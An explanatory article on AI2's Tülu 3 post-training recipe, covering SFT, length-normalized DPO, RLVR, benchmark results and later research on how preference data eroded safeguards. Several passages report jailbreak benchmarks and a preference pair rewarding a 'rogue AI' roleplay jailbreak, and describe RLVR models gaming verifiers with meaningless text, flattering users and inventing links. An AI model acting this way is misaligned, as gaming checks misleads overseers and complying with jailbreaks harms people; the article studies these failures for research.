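# Tülu 3: AI2's open post-training recipe and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

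## What Tülu 3 released and how well its models scored

Tülu 3 is a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, released in November 2024 along with the data and code behind them. AI2 started from Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had put online for anyone to download, and trained it to be an assistant. Companies that do this mostly keep the details private, but Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe the whole procedure in *Tülu 3*, including much that did not work.

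### From base model to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't train it specifically to answer questions. Post-training is all the training that comes afterward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by the Tülu 3 paper's first author, illustrates its effect with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a treaty about plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, which AI2 made by post-training that same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

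The standard sequence dates from 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues) described how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. In the first step, supervised finetuning (SFT), OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate responses that labelers had written to about 13,000 prompts.

Writing good responses is slow, and it is easier to say which of two responses is better. So in the second step the labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model. This is a language model altered to output a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. For every pair in which labelers preferred response y_w to response y_l, training minimizes

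$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores thus becomes a prediction: equal scores mean a labeler is as likely to pick one response as the other, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance of picking the higher. The target is a noisy one, as the labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

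The third step is reinforcement learning. The model in training, now called the policy, receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The policy does not simply chase the score, however. It maximizes

$$r(x,y)-\beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

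where π is the probability the policy gives to the response and π_SFT the probability that the model from the first step would have given it. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets how heavily it weighs. It is there because the reward model has only seen the sort of text the earlier model writes. Further afield its scores stop tracking what people like, and a policy with no such restraint tends to find responses that score well and read badly. Researchers call this overoptimization.

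Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Why open recipes fell behind

Cost was part of the reason. Lambert estimates that the human data cost $100,000 to $1 million, more than academic and volunteer groups could pay. He also recalls that many people in 2023 doubted that anything beyond SFT was needed. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in May 2023, made the preference step much cheaper by training on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Zephyr and AI2's Tülu 2 showed in late 2023 that DPO worked.

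Then progress stalled again. A year later, open groups were still relying on a single preference dataset, UltraFeedback, with about 60,000 examples, according to Lambert's launch post, *Tülu 3: The next era in open post-training* (2024). Meta had about 200 people working on post-training. Its report on Llama 3.1 described a process with many more stages and far more data than anything in the academic literature, but not in enough detail for others to copy it. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models. Lambert and colleagues found that developers had not released the post-training data for any of the site's top 50 models as of November 20, 2024.

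AI2 aimed to start from Meta's base models and beat Meta's own finished assistants, the Llama 3.1 Instruct models.

### What AI2 published, and what stays closed

The November release contained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B). A 405B model followed on January 30, 2025. For each size, AI2 posted the finished model and the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from after the two earlier training stages, SFT and DPO. The finished model also went through a third stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The intermediate checkpoints let outsiders see at which stage a behavior appeared or vanished.

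AI2 also released the training data for all three stages, the training code and the evaluation code. On its project page, AI2 calls the data "the most important piece of the puzzle" and the piece that other developers reveal least about.

The largest limit on Tülu 3's openness is that it is built on Meta's Llama base models. Meta published their weights but not the text it trained them on. The European Open Source AI Index's *Tülu* entry therefore records that nothing is known about the pretraining data, and it lists the finished 405B model under Meta's community license. A researcher who finds an odd belief or habit in Tülu 3 can search the post-training data for its origin, but not the pretraining data. AI2's Olmo series, which AI2 pretrains itself, does not have this gap.

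Lambert and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, write much of the post-training data, including many of the prompts and many of the responses that Tülu 3 learned to imitate. The responses are public, but nobody outside OpenAI can say what training made GPT-4o write them that way, so OpenAI in effect made some of the decisions about how Tülu 3 should behave. Competitors may not be free to use the same method. Lambert noted at the launch that large labs generate data with their own models partly because GPT-4's terms of service rule out training on its outputs.

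Finally, a published recipe is of limited use to a group that cannot afford the hardware to run it. The 405B model needed 256 GPUs running in parallel, and AI2 stopped its last stage early for lack of computing power, as the institute reported in *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes to surpass the performance of DeepSeek* (2025). In a November 2026 talk at Cornell, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warned that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of its cost.

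### Keeping the tests honest

Lambert and colleagues split their benchmarks into two groups to guard against overfitting. A team that tries hundreds of data mixtures and keeps whichever scores best will fit its models to the tests, even if no test question enters the training data.

AI2 used the development suite to guide its work on Tülu 3. The suite produces twelve scores, which count equally toward the average. Ten cover knowledge (MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA), reasoning (BigBenchHard and DROP), mathematics (GSM8K's school word problems and MATH's competition problems), programming (HumanEval and a stricter version of it), and instruction following (IFEval, where a program checks whether a response obeys constraints such as a word limit). AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model judges a response to be better than one from GPT-4 Turbo. The twelfth score is the average of six safety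 benchmarks.

The unseen suite tests most of the same skills with different material, such as MMLU-Pro in place of MMLU and BigCodeBench in place of HumanEval. The team did not look at these scores while making decisions. Good scores on both suites therefore suggest that a model has learned the skills rather than just fitted the development benchmarks.

The team also checked the training data for leaked test questions by matching text. It looked for 8-grams, runs of eight consecutive tokens, that a test question shared with a training example. A question counted as overlapping if these matches covered more than half of its tokens, and a training dataset counted as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in an evaluation. AI2 removed datasets that were contaminated with unseen benchmarks. For development benchmarks, it sometimes removed only the matching examples when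 losing the whole dataset would have hurt the model.

The check found serious overlap with benchmarks in some popular public datasets. One code dataset overlapped with 116 of HumanEval's 164 problems (70.7%). Any model trained on that dataset has in effect seen most of the test, so its HumanEval score is a poor measure of how well it programs.

The rule will usually miss a reworded or translated question, because such a question shares few 8-grams with the original. AI2 also could search only the data it had, which did not include Meta's training data for Llama.

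### The scores

All the results here date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger models have long since overtaken every system tested. The results are still useful for judging whether an open recipe matched the closed recipes of its time.

On the development suite, Lambert and colleagues report an average of 76.2 for Tülu 3 70B, against 74.1 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 72.8 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, so comparing them isolates the effect of post-training fairly well.

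These leads are less solid than the averages suggest, though. Most of Tülu 3's lead over Llama comes from two of the twelve scores, safety (88.3 to 76.5) and AlpacaEval 2 (49.8 to 33.4). Without those two, the models are about level. The lead over Qwen depends on DROP, a reading test on which Qwen scored 34.2 while the other two models scored in the seventies. The paper attributes low scores like this one mostly to formatting, meaning that the model did not present its answer in the form the scoring program expected. If Qwen had scored in the mid-seventies on DROP, its average would have been about 76, the same as Tülu 3's.

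The small Tülu 3 model averages 65.1, below Qwen 2.5 7B's 66.5. Tülu 3 appeared to be ahead at launch, when AI2's November 2024 model card gave Qwen an average of only 57.8 and a MATH score of 14.8. The later version of the paper gives Qwen 69.9 on MATH. Qwen had not changed, so the difference must come from how AI2 prompted it or extracted its answers. Gaps of one or two points in any of these tables are probably best treated as ties.

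Qwen's lead at this size depends on MATH, where Tülu 3 8B scored 43.7. Without MATH, Tülu 3's average is just under a point higher than Qwen's. Qwen's MATH score may be inflated. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave base models the first 60% of each of 500 problems from the MATH test set and had them continue the text. Qwen 2.5 7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 21.2% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model did so for any problem in a set released after both models. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data contained test problems, but it doesn't show how many points they added to Qwen's score, and Qwen may well be better at mathematics anyway.

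For the 405B model AI2 used ten scores instead of twelve and gave the average with and without safety.

| Model | Without safety | With safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.0 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 78.1 | 79.0 |
| Hermes 3 405B | 74.4 | 73.5 |

AI2 announced this as "competitive or superior performance" to DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. "Competitive" is fair for GPT-4o, which is ahead in both columns. "Superior" is accurate for DeepSeek V3, though Tülu 3 leads it by only one point when safety is excluded. The larger gap in the second column, which includes safety, looks like an arithmetic error. The same table gives DeepSeek V3 a safety score of 72.2, and averaging that with the other nine scores gives 78.3, not the listed 75.9. With that correction, Tülu 3 leads by about two and a half points instead of five.

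Llama 3.1 Instruct outscores Tülu 3 on the unseen suite at both sizes, by 36.4 to 34.2 at 8B and by 51.3 to 47.2 at 70B, which weakens the claim to have beaten Meta. At 70B, Tülu 3 leads by two points on the benchmarks that AI2 tuned against but trails by four on the unseen ones. Part of the difference arises because the unseen suite has no safety tests, and safety was one of Tülu 3's strongest areas. Part is probably overfitting, which the split was meant to expose. Lambert and colleagues also caution that Meta may have trained on the unseen benchmarks or tuned against them, which nobody outside the company can check without its data.

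## Supervised and preference tuning, and tracing safety losses to the data

Tülu 3's first two training stages produced nearly all of its benchmark gains. The 70B model averaged 72.6 on the development suite after SFT and 76.2 after DPO, and its average did not change in the last stage. Safety scores, however, were highest right after SFT for both the 8B and 70B models, and were lower after each later stage.

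### Supervised finetuning

SFT adjusts the model's weights to make each token of an example response more probable. The method involves few design choices, so most of the work goes into selecting the examples.

Lambert and colleagues started from about 23 million candidate prompts, nearly 22 million of them from a single mathematics collection, and used 939,344 for SFT. About 70% of these came from public datasets. The largest sources were 107,276 programming tasks, 100,000 prompts that real users had sent to GPT-4 (from the WildChat collection) and 100,000 multilingual prompts. About 111,000 prompts concerned safety and related cases where a model should not simply comply, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into helping) and harmless requests that look harmful but should be answered. The team left out ShareGPT, a popular collection of chatbot conversations,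 because the users who posted them had not agreed to their use in training.

GPT-4o wrote the other 30%. A model asked for thousands of math problems tends to repeat itself, so the team used about 250,000 personas, which are short descriptions of people such as "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks". Each request included one persona and asked for a problem to match. This produced about 220,000 math problems, 35,000 Python tasks and 30,000 instructions with checkable constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs.

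For public prompts, the team generally kept responses written by people or frontier models and used GPT-4o to replace those from weaker models. GPT-4o also answered the persona prompts, except for the Python tasks, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved.

To decide on the proportions, the team first looked for the mixture that scored best on each skill, ignoring the other skills. The specialist models trained on these mixtures gave a rough ceiling for each benchmark. The team then combined the mixtures, and added, removed or shrank datasets where the general model lagged behind the specialists.

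Afterward the team retrained the 8B model several times, leaving out one kind of data each time.

| 8B model after SFT | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 72.8 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without persona data | 53.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without math data | 70.6 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| Without safety data | 71.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
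| Without WildChat | 70.1 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 7.5 | 95.2 |

The persona data helped mostly with instruction following. The GSM8K score is slightly higher without the persona data, although the paper lists GSM8K among the skills it improved. IFEval rose by 19 points, but the team wrote the instruction-following prompts around the 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests, so the model may have improved less at following other kinds.

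Removing the safety data lowered the safety score by 18 points and every other benchmark score by less than two. Lambert and colleagues conclude that safety data is "orthogonal" to the rest of the data, meaning a developer can add it at this stage without giving up the model's other skills.

Random variation can obscure small differences like these. Five 8B runs that differed only in their random seed had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, but three 70B runs ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. AI2 kept the best run at each size.

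### Building the preference pairs

Where OpenAI had paid labelers to compare responses, AI2 mostly used GPT-4o, in a pipeline adapted from the one behind UltraFeedback:

1. The team chose prompts. Some came from the SFT mixture, some were unused prompts from the same sources, and some were new, including old instructions with an added constraint.
2. For each prompt, four models picked at random from a pool of open and closed models wrote a response. For some prompts, one response came from the Tülu 3 SFT model itself, which makes it on-policy data.
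3. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness.
4. The response with the highest mean rating became the chosen one. A random pick from the lower-rated responses became the rejected one.

The final sets contained 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model. About 20,000 of the 8B pairs were made without ratings. For these, GPT-4o loosened one constraint in a prompt, and the response to the looser prompt, which broke the original constraint, served as the rejected response.

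Adding new prompts to the preference data improved performance, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not. Recombining UltraFeedback's responses to expand it from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs barely changed the average score. Prompts that the model had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, though the best mixture contained both. Adding on-policy responses, which the model itself generated, also raised the average. This is probably because such pairs correct mistakes the model makes, whereas comparisons between two other models' responses may concern mistakes it would never make.

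The choice of judge made little difference. The team had five models rate the same 10,000 sets of responses, then trained a model on each judge's ratings. GPT-4o's ratings led to an average score of 57.3, Llama 3.1 405B's to 57.2, and the weakest judge's to 56.6. AI2 chose GPT-4o for its price and convenience. Another group could probably use an open-weight judge instead with almost no loss, at least on these benchmarks.

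### Length-normalized DPO

DPO compares the scores of two responses, as InstructGPT's reward model did, but here a response's score is how much more probable the policy makes it than the SFT model did. Tülu 3 uses a variant that divides this score by the length of the response. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

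where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. AI2 set β to 5.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chosen response has 100 tokens and its log-ratio (the logarithm in the first term) has risen to +10, while the rejected response has 200 tokens and a log-ratio of −10. The first term is then 5/100 × 10 = 0.5 and the second is 5/200 × (−10) = −0.25. The margin between them is 0.75, so the loss is −log σ(0.75), or about 0.39, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios are zero.

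Plain DPO does not divide the log-ratio by response length, so a long response can build up a large log-ratio from tiny changes to each of its many tokens. People and AI judges both tend to prefer longer responses, and dividing by length is meant to keep the model from learning that preference too strongly.

The team compared methods by training an early SFT checkpoint, which averaged 55.7, on UltraFeedback. Length-normalized DPO reached 57.3. The best results for the other methods were all below the starting score, at 55.5 for PPO, 55.2 for plain DPO and 52.9 for SimPO, a related method that uses no reference model. But the team tried six settings for length-normalized DPO, with results from 46.8 to 57.3, compared with two each for PPO and SimPO and one for plain DPO, so some of its lead may come from the extra tuning.

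In a later comparison on AI2's own preference data, PPO scored slightly below DPO. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (servers with eight GPUs each) and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as much machine time. The team had trained PPO's reward model only once, without tuning it, and says that more effort might have raised PPO's scores. The result therefore supports choosing DPO because it needs less compute, but doesn't establish that it is the better algorithm. AI2 kept PPO for the final stage, RLVR.

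### Safety after each stage

Five of the six safety benchmarks mainly measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. The sixth, XSTest, mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that resemble them, and a model loses points for refusing the safe ones.

| 8B model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
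| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

The safety losses are mostly on jailbreaks. Do-Anything-Now takes harmful requests from HarmBench and wraps them in text meant to persuade a chatbot to ignore its rules. The final model refuses about 95% of HarmBench's requests when asked directly, but only 62% of the wrapped ones. Out of 300 wrapped prompts, the model complied with about 35 after SFT and 114 at the end of training.

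The 70B model's score on this set falls similarly, from 93.7 to 69.0 after DPO and 67.7 in the final model, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scores higher on this set, at 80.0, even though Tülu 3 70B has the higher safety average.

The rise on XSTest suggests that the 8B model also became less prone to refuse safe requests. Some of the drop elsewhere may therefore come from a general shift toward answering, which users would partly welcome. But XSTest rose by only three points while Do-Anything-Now fell by 26, so the change was for the worse overall if resistance to jailbreaks matters.

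These scores can't separate the effect of DPO itself from the effect of the preference pairs. The pairs are a plausible cause of the safety loss, because GPT-4o rated responses on four qualities and harmlessness was not one of them. A response that complies with a jailbreak could easily score higher on helpfulness and instruction following than a refusal. The benchmarks also use a refusal classifier, so a vague, useless answer to a harmful request counts as a failure, just as a dangerous one does.

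### Tracing the loss to individual pairs

Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, looked for the cause in the data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what DPO would teach a model before running it. They worked mainly with Dolci, the open post-training data of AI2's Olmo 3, which includes 259,922 preference pairs.

They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into about 65,000 features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable thing, such as the wording of a refusal. They grouped features that tend to fire together into 814 clusters, and ran both responses of every preference pair through the model to see which features fired on each.

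Next they sorted the pairs into 512 groups by topic, without regard to which response was the chosen one. For each group B and feature cluster m they calculated

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}_{i\in B}(u_{i,m})-\operatorname{mean}_{i\notin B}(u_{i,m})$$

where u is positive if the cluster's features fire more widely on the chosen response of pair i, and negative if they fire more widely on the rejected one. If Δ is strongly negative for refusal features in a group of crime stories, the pairs in that group favor compliance more than the rest of the dataset does. Subtracting the average outside the group removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as chosen responses being longer.

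To test the predictions, the team ran DPO and compared the model's responses before and after. The predicted changes in feature clusters accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which starts from particular kinds of prompts, reached an R² of 0.58. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so they show less about how well the method predicts behavior on unfamiliar prompts. Predicting a shift in internal features is also easier than predicting how often a model will help with a given crime.

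The method flagged pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's plain-language account of the work, describes a prompt asking the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and find a dealer for a substance. The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses. The model's behavior changed accordingly. When asked to help with a thriller in which a character has illegally made a handgun fully automatic, the model refused before DPO and tried to comply afterward.

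Bhalla and colleagues found the same loss of safeguards in Llama 3.1 8B and two Olmo models trained on Dolci, and in Llama 3.1 70B trained on Tülu 3's data. In all four cases, the SFT model refused more harmful requests than the DPO model, but also more harmless ones. These results reproduce the pattern in AI2's own scores and extend it to a second dataset.

They then tried to keep the accuracy gains from DPO without the safety loss. One approach was to filter out the suspect pairs. Another was reward shaping, which changes the reward r to

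$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\, s(x,y)$$

where s measures how strongly a response expresses an unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the correction. With the sign reversed, the same term rewards a wanted concept, such as refusing harmful requests. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only remove a lesson from the data, while a large enough λ can push the model further toward refusal than the data ever would. A third method, which adds a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behavior so that the model need not learn it as a habit, gave no consistent improvement.

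Other problems were harder to fix. DPO on Dolci taught the model to add links to answers on sensitive topics, nearly all of them made up. It also taught the model to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, and to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas and kill nearby fish. The best fixes reduced these behaviors on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the links. Filtering the fan fiction out of the preference data did not stop the model from writing it, and the team found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the SFT data.

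Goodfire is building the method into a product, and its blog post is more optimistic than the paper. The post presents debugging as a way to improve safety and performance together, but in the paper that result depends heavily on the choice of method. There is strong evidence that DPO on these datasets weakens safeguards, and good evidence that the flagged pairs contribute. It is less clear how much of the loss those pairs explain. AI2 says in its September 2026 account of the study that Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to them.

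Outsiders can't trace a safety loss to the training data with an ordinary open-weight release. They can measure how often jailbreaks succeed against Llama 3.1 Instruct, but Meta has not published the checkpoint from before preference tuning, so they can't tell which training stage made the model more vulnerable. Without the preference pairs, they also can't look for the cause or retrain the model with it removed.

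### Other alignment research on the open data

Goodfire had found a related problem in OLMo 2, an earlier AI2 model. *Probe based data attribution* reports that the 7B model refuses certain harmful requests after SFT but complies with them after DPO if they include a formatting constraint. Most tests of methods for tracing behavior to data rely on examples that researchers planted. This behavior is a more realistic test because it arose by accident in a real training run. The researchers could see it only because AI2 had released the checkpoints from both stages.

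Tracing has limits, though. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes attempts to remove behaviors from an Olmo 3 model by filtering its SFT data. Many broad behaviors still appeared even when the model trained only on narrow slices of the data, such as coding examples. The explanation, offered as a best guess, is that SFT shifts the model into a general assistant-like mode that brings these behaviors with it, so no small set of examples is responsible. Refusal was the main exception and responded much better to filtering. If this is right, Goodfire picked one of the more traceable behaviors, and its success may not carry over to others. The post's experiments used a 1% sample of the data and trained only a small set of added weights, so full-scale training could turn out differently.

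Open data also helps researchers test the tools they use to inspect models. They often build a "model organism", a model with a deliberately planted behavior, and check whether a tool can detect the behavior. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that detection depends strongly on how the researchers plant the behavior. In one experiment, regenerating the training data with a different pipeline made the behavior consistently harder to detect, though by widely varying margins. With OLMo, the researchers could plant a behavior by modifying the original post-training, which is closer to how an accidental flaw would arise. With Google's Gemma, they had to start from the finished model and add another round of DPO, using OLMo's preference data.

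## Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards in Tülu 3

RLVR, the last stage of Tülu 3's training, keeps InstructGPT's reinforcement learning setup, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a verifier, the program that checks each response. For a prompt x and a response y, Lambert and colleagues maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[v(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

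where π is the policy and π_ref is the DPO model it started from. The reward v is 10 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if not, with no partial credit. The team chose 10 after some pilot runs and did not tune it further. The KL term averages InstructGPT's log-ratio penalty over the policy's responses, with π_ref in place of π_SFT.

### One problem, step by step

The reward of 10 and the β of 0.05 below are AI2's settings for the final 8B model. The other numbers are illustrative.

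1. The policy receives a problem: a baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls and sells 58 rolls, so how many remain? It samples a response: "6 × 12 = 72. 72 − 58 = 14. The answer is 14."
2. The verifier extracts the last number in the response, 14, and compares it with the known answer. They match, so the reward is 10.
3. Suppose the log-probability of this response is 4 higher under the policy than under the DPO model. The KL deduction is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, which leaves 9.8.
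4. A separate network, the value model, had predicted 7. The response did 2.8 better than that, so PPO makes its tokens more likely.

If the policy had instead written "6 × 12 = 62" and answered 4, the reward would have been 0. After a KL deduction of, say, 0.1, the result would be 7.1 below the prediction, and PPO would make those tokens less likely. PPO also limits how much it learns from any one batch. Once a token in a good response has become 20% more likely than it was when the policy wrote it, PPO stops raising its probability.

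A response that reaches the length limit without ending gets a penalty of −10. Without this penalty, it would score no lower than a wrong answer.

### The value model and the two sets of GPUs

The verifier gives one number for a whole response, which doesn't show where the response went wrong. The value model helps with this because, as Lambert explains, it is an extra copy of the language model that predicts, at every token, how much reward is still to come. In the baker example, the prediction might fall from 7 to 1 right after "6 × 12 = 62", and PPO would then reduce the probability of the tokens that contain the mistake the most. Algorithms without a value model give every token in a response the same credit.

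Using a value model means training another network and holding it in memory. For the 405B policy, AI2 saved computing power by using one with only 8 billion parameters.

Generating responses and updating weights also use GPU memory differently, so AI2 gave each job its own GPUs and ran both at once. In the 405B run, 16 GPUs took about 550 seconds to generate a batch of responses, and the other 240 took about 1,500 seconds to train on a batch. If the two groups had taken turns, the 240 training GPUs would have been idle for more than a quarter of the time.

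The drawback is that the policy trains on responses from a slightly older version of itself. If generation runs far ahead of training, the delay can vary and make results hard to reproduce. AI2 kept the delay constant by always training on the second-latest batch.

### Prompts and verifiers

The team assembled 29,946 prompts, half of them mathematics and half instructions with a checkable constraint.

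| Source | Prompts | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training set | 7,473 | The last number in the response equals the known answer |
| MATH training set | 7,500 | The extracted answer matches the known answer |
| Instructions with constraints | 14,973 | The response satisfies the constraint |

Answers to MATH problems can be formulas, so the verifier looks for them after a standard closing phrase, inside a box command, and between the last two dollar signs, which mark mathematical notation.

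The team made the constraint prompts by taking random instructions from Tülu 2's SFT data and adding constraints of the types that IFEval tests. Each type has its own function that checks only the constraint, so a response can earn the full 10 points without carrying out the instruction.

Each GSM8K training prompt begins with the same eight worked examples that AI2 uses to measure the GSM8K score. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice with the format rather than from better arithmetic.

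### What the ablations found

Before the final runs, the team tested parts of the method on an experimental DPO checkpoint, with β from 0.1 down to 0.01 and in some cases 0.001. They trained on GSM8K, MATH and the constraint prompts separately. Each time, the model improved on the matching test set, though its average over all benchmarks did not always rise. A smaller β let the policy move further from its starting point but did not reliably increase reward on the two math sets.

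The team then found that starting the value model from a general reward model gave better GSM8K and average scores than starting it from the DPO checkpoint, probably because a reward model has already learned to score responses. So Tülu 3's version of RLVR still requires training a reward model, even though the reward no longer comes from that model.

Adding the reward model's score to the verifier's lowered GSM8K results and made the averages noisier.

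The team also ran RLVR from the weaker SFT model instead of the DPO model. This run reached the same training reward, but with a larger KL divergence and usually worse test set results, so training reward alone is a poor guide to performance on new problems.

The team tried online DPO, in which a reward model compares pairs of responses the policy has just written, but dropped it because it barely improved GSM8K scores and lowered MATH scores. The team also dropped rejection sampling, which turns the best of several responses into new training data, because the gains were small for the computing power they took.

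### Gains and cost

| | 8B DPO | 8B final | 70B DPO | 70B final | 405B DPO | 405B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Average | 64.7 | 65.1 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

At 8B, all three targeted scores rose, but the average rose by only 0.4 points. Changing the random seed had moved the 8B SFT average by 0.3, so a change of this size could easily be due to chance. The MATH and IFEval gains are also slightly overstated, because the team compared checkpoints every 100 steps and kept the one that did best on those two benchmarks. The GSM8K gain of 3.3 points is more convincing. Some 8B runs scored higher, reaching 89.4 on GSM8K or 84.8 on IFEval, but they tended to lose points on other benchmarks.

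RLVR barely changed the 70B model. Lambert and colleagues say its GSM8K score was probably already close to the ceiling. The policy also stayed very near its starting point, with a KL well below 1 throughout, which they attribute to a low learning rate. A higher rate had made the KL rise sharply and the average score fall. The paper gives β for this run as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another, and the larger value would also help explain why the model moved so little. Either way, this run is weak evidence about what RLVR can do for a 70B model.

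For the 405B model, the team trained on MATH alone because GSM8K was nearly saturated and the constraint prompts had not helped much in early runs. The MATH score rose by more than 5 points within 25 steps and by 7.4 points after 75, when AI2 stopped the run. The score was still climbing, and the policy had trained on about 139,000 responses, less than half of the 300,000 configured.

That is the largest gain from RLVR in the paper, but nearly half of it reversed a loss from the previous stage, DPO, which had lowered the 405B model's MATH score from 63.4 after SFT to 59.9. The final model scored 3.9 points higher than the SFT model. The fast early rise fits this explanation, since recovering a skill should be quicker than learning a new one.

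RLVR used a lot of compute for how much it raised Tülu 3's average benchmark score. The final runs took 520 GPU-hours for the 8B model (65 hours on 8 GPUs), 2,880 for the 70B (60 hours on 48 GPUs) and 11,776 for the 405B (46 hours on 256 GPUs). Training the reward model used to initialize the value model took another 72 GPU-hours. By contrast, the DPO run that AI2 compared with PPO took about 32 GPU-hours.

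### Overoptimization

Overoptimization can still occur when a verifier provides the reward. In the GSM8K experiments, average scores generally fell as the policy's KL divergence from the initial model grew, even though the policy was rewarded for correct answers. In one set of runs, however, the average was highest at the largest KL divergence.

The constraint prompts gave the clearest failures. With β at 0.01, some models wrote meaningless text that satisfied the verifier.

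The objective itself does not favor such text. In Lambert's textbook, the policy that exactly maximizes a reward r with a KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In RLVR the reward takes only two values, so the exponential multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor. The ideal policy therefore produces accepted responses in the same proportions as the DPO model, and almost never produces the others. If the DPO model rarely produced gibberish that met the constraint, the ideal policy would rarely produce it too. The ideal policy would also not need to move far from the DPO model. For a prompt on which the DPO model succeeds 80% of the time, the required KL is only log(1/0.8), or about 0.22.

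PPO only approximates this ideal. It learns from the responses it samples, and if a strange one passes verification, PPO makes it more likely. The KL penalty is then the main constraint on the policy. Suppose a strange response has a log-ratio of 100. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 10, which cancels the whole reward of 10. With β at 0.01, the penalty is only 1, leaving 9.

A larger β did not completely remove overoptimization. The paper also prints responses from a model trained with β = 0.1 as examples without overoptimization, but one of them fails to answer its prompt. The prompt asks for the length of a pen, in five paragraphs separated by dividers, and the response contains only the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5" with dividers between them.

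### Why a verifier is still a proxy

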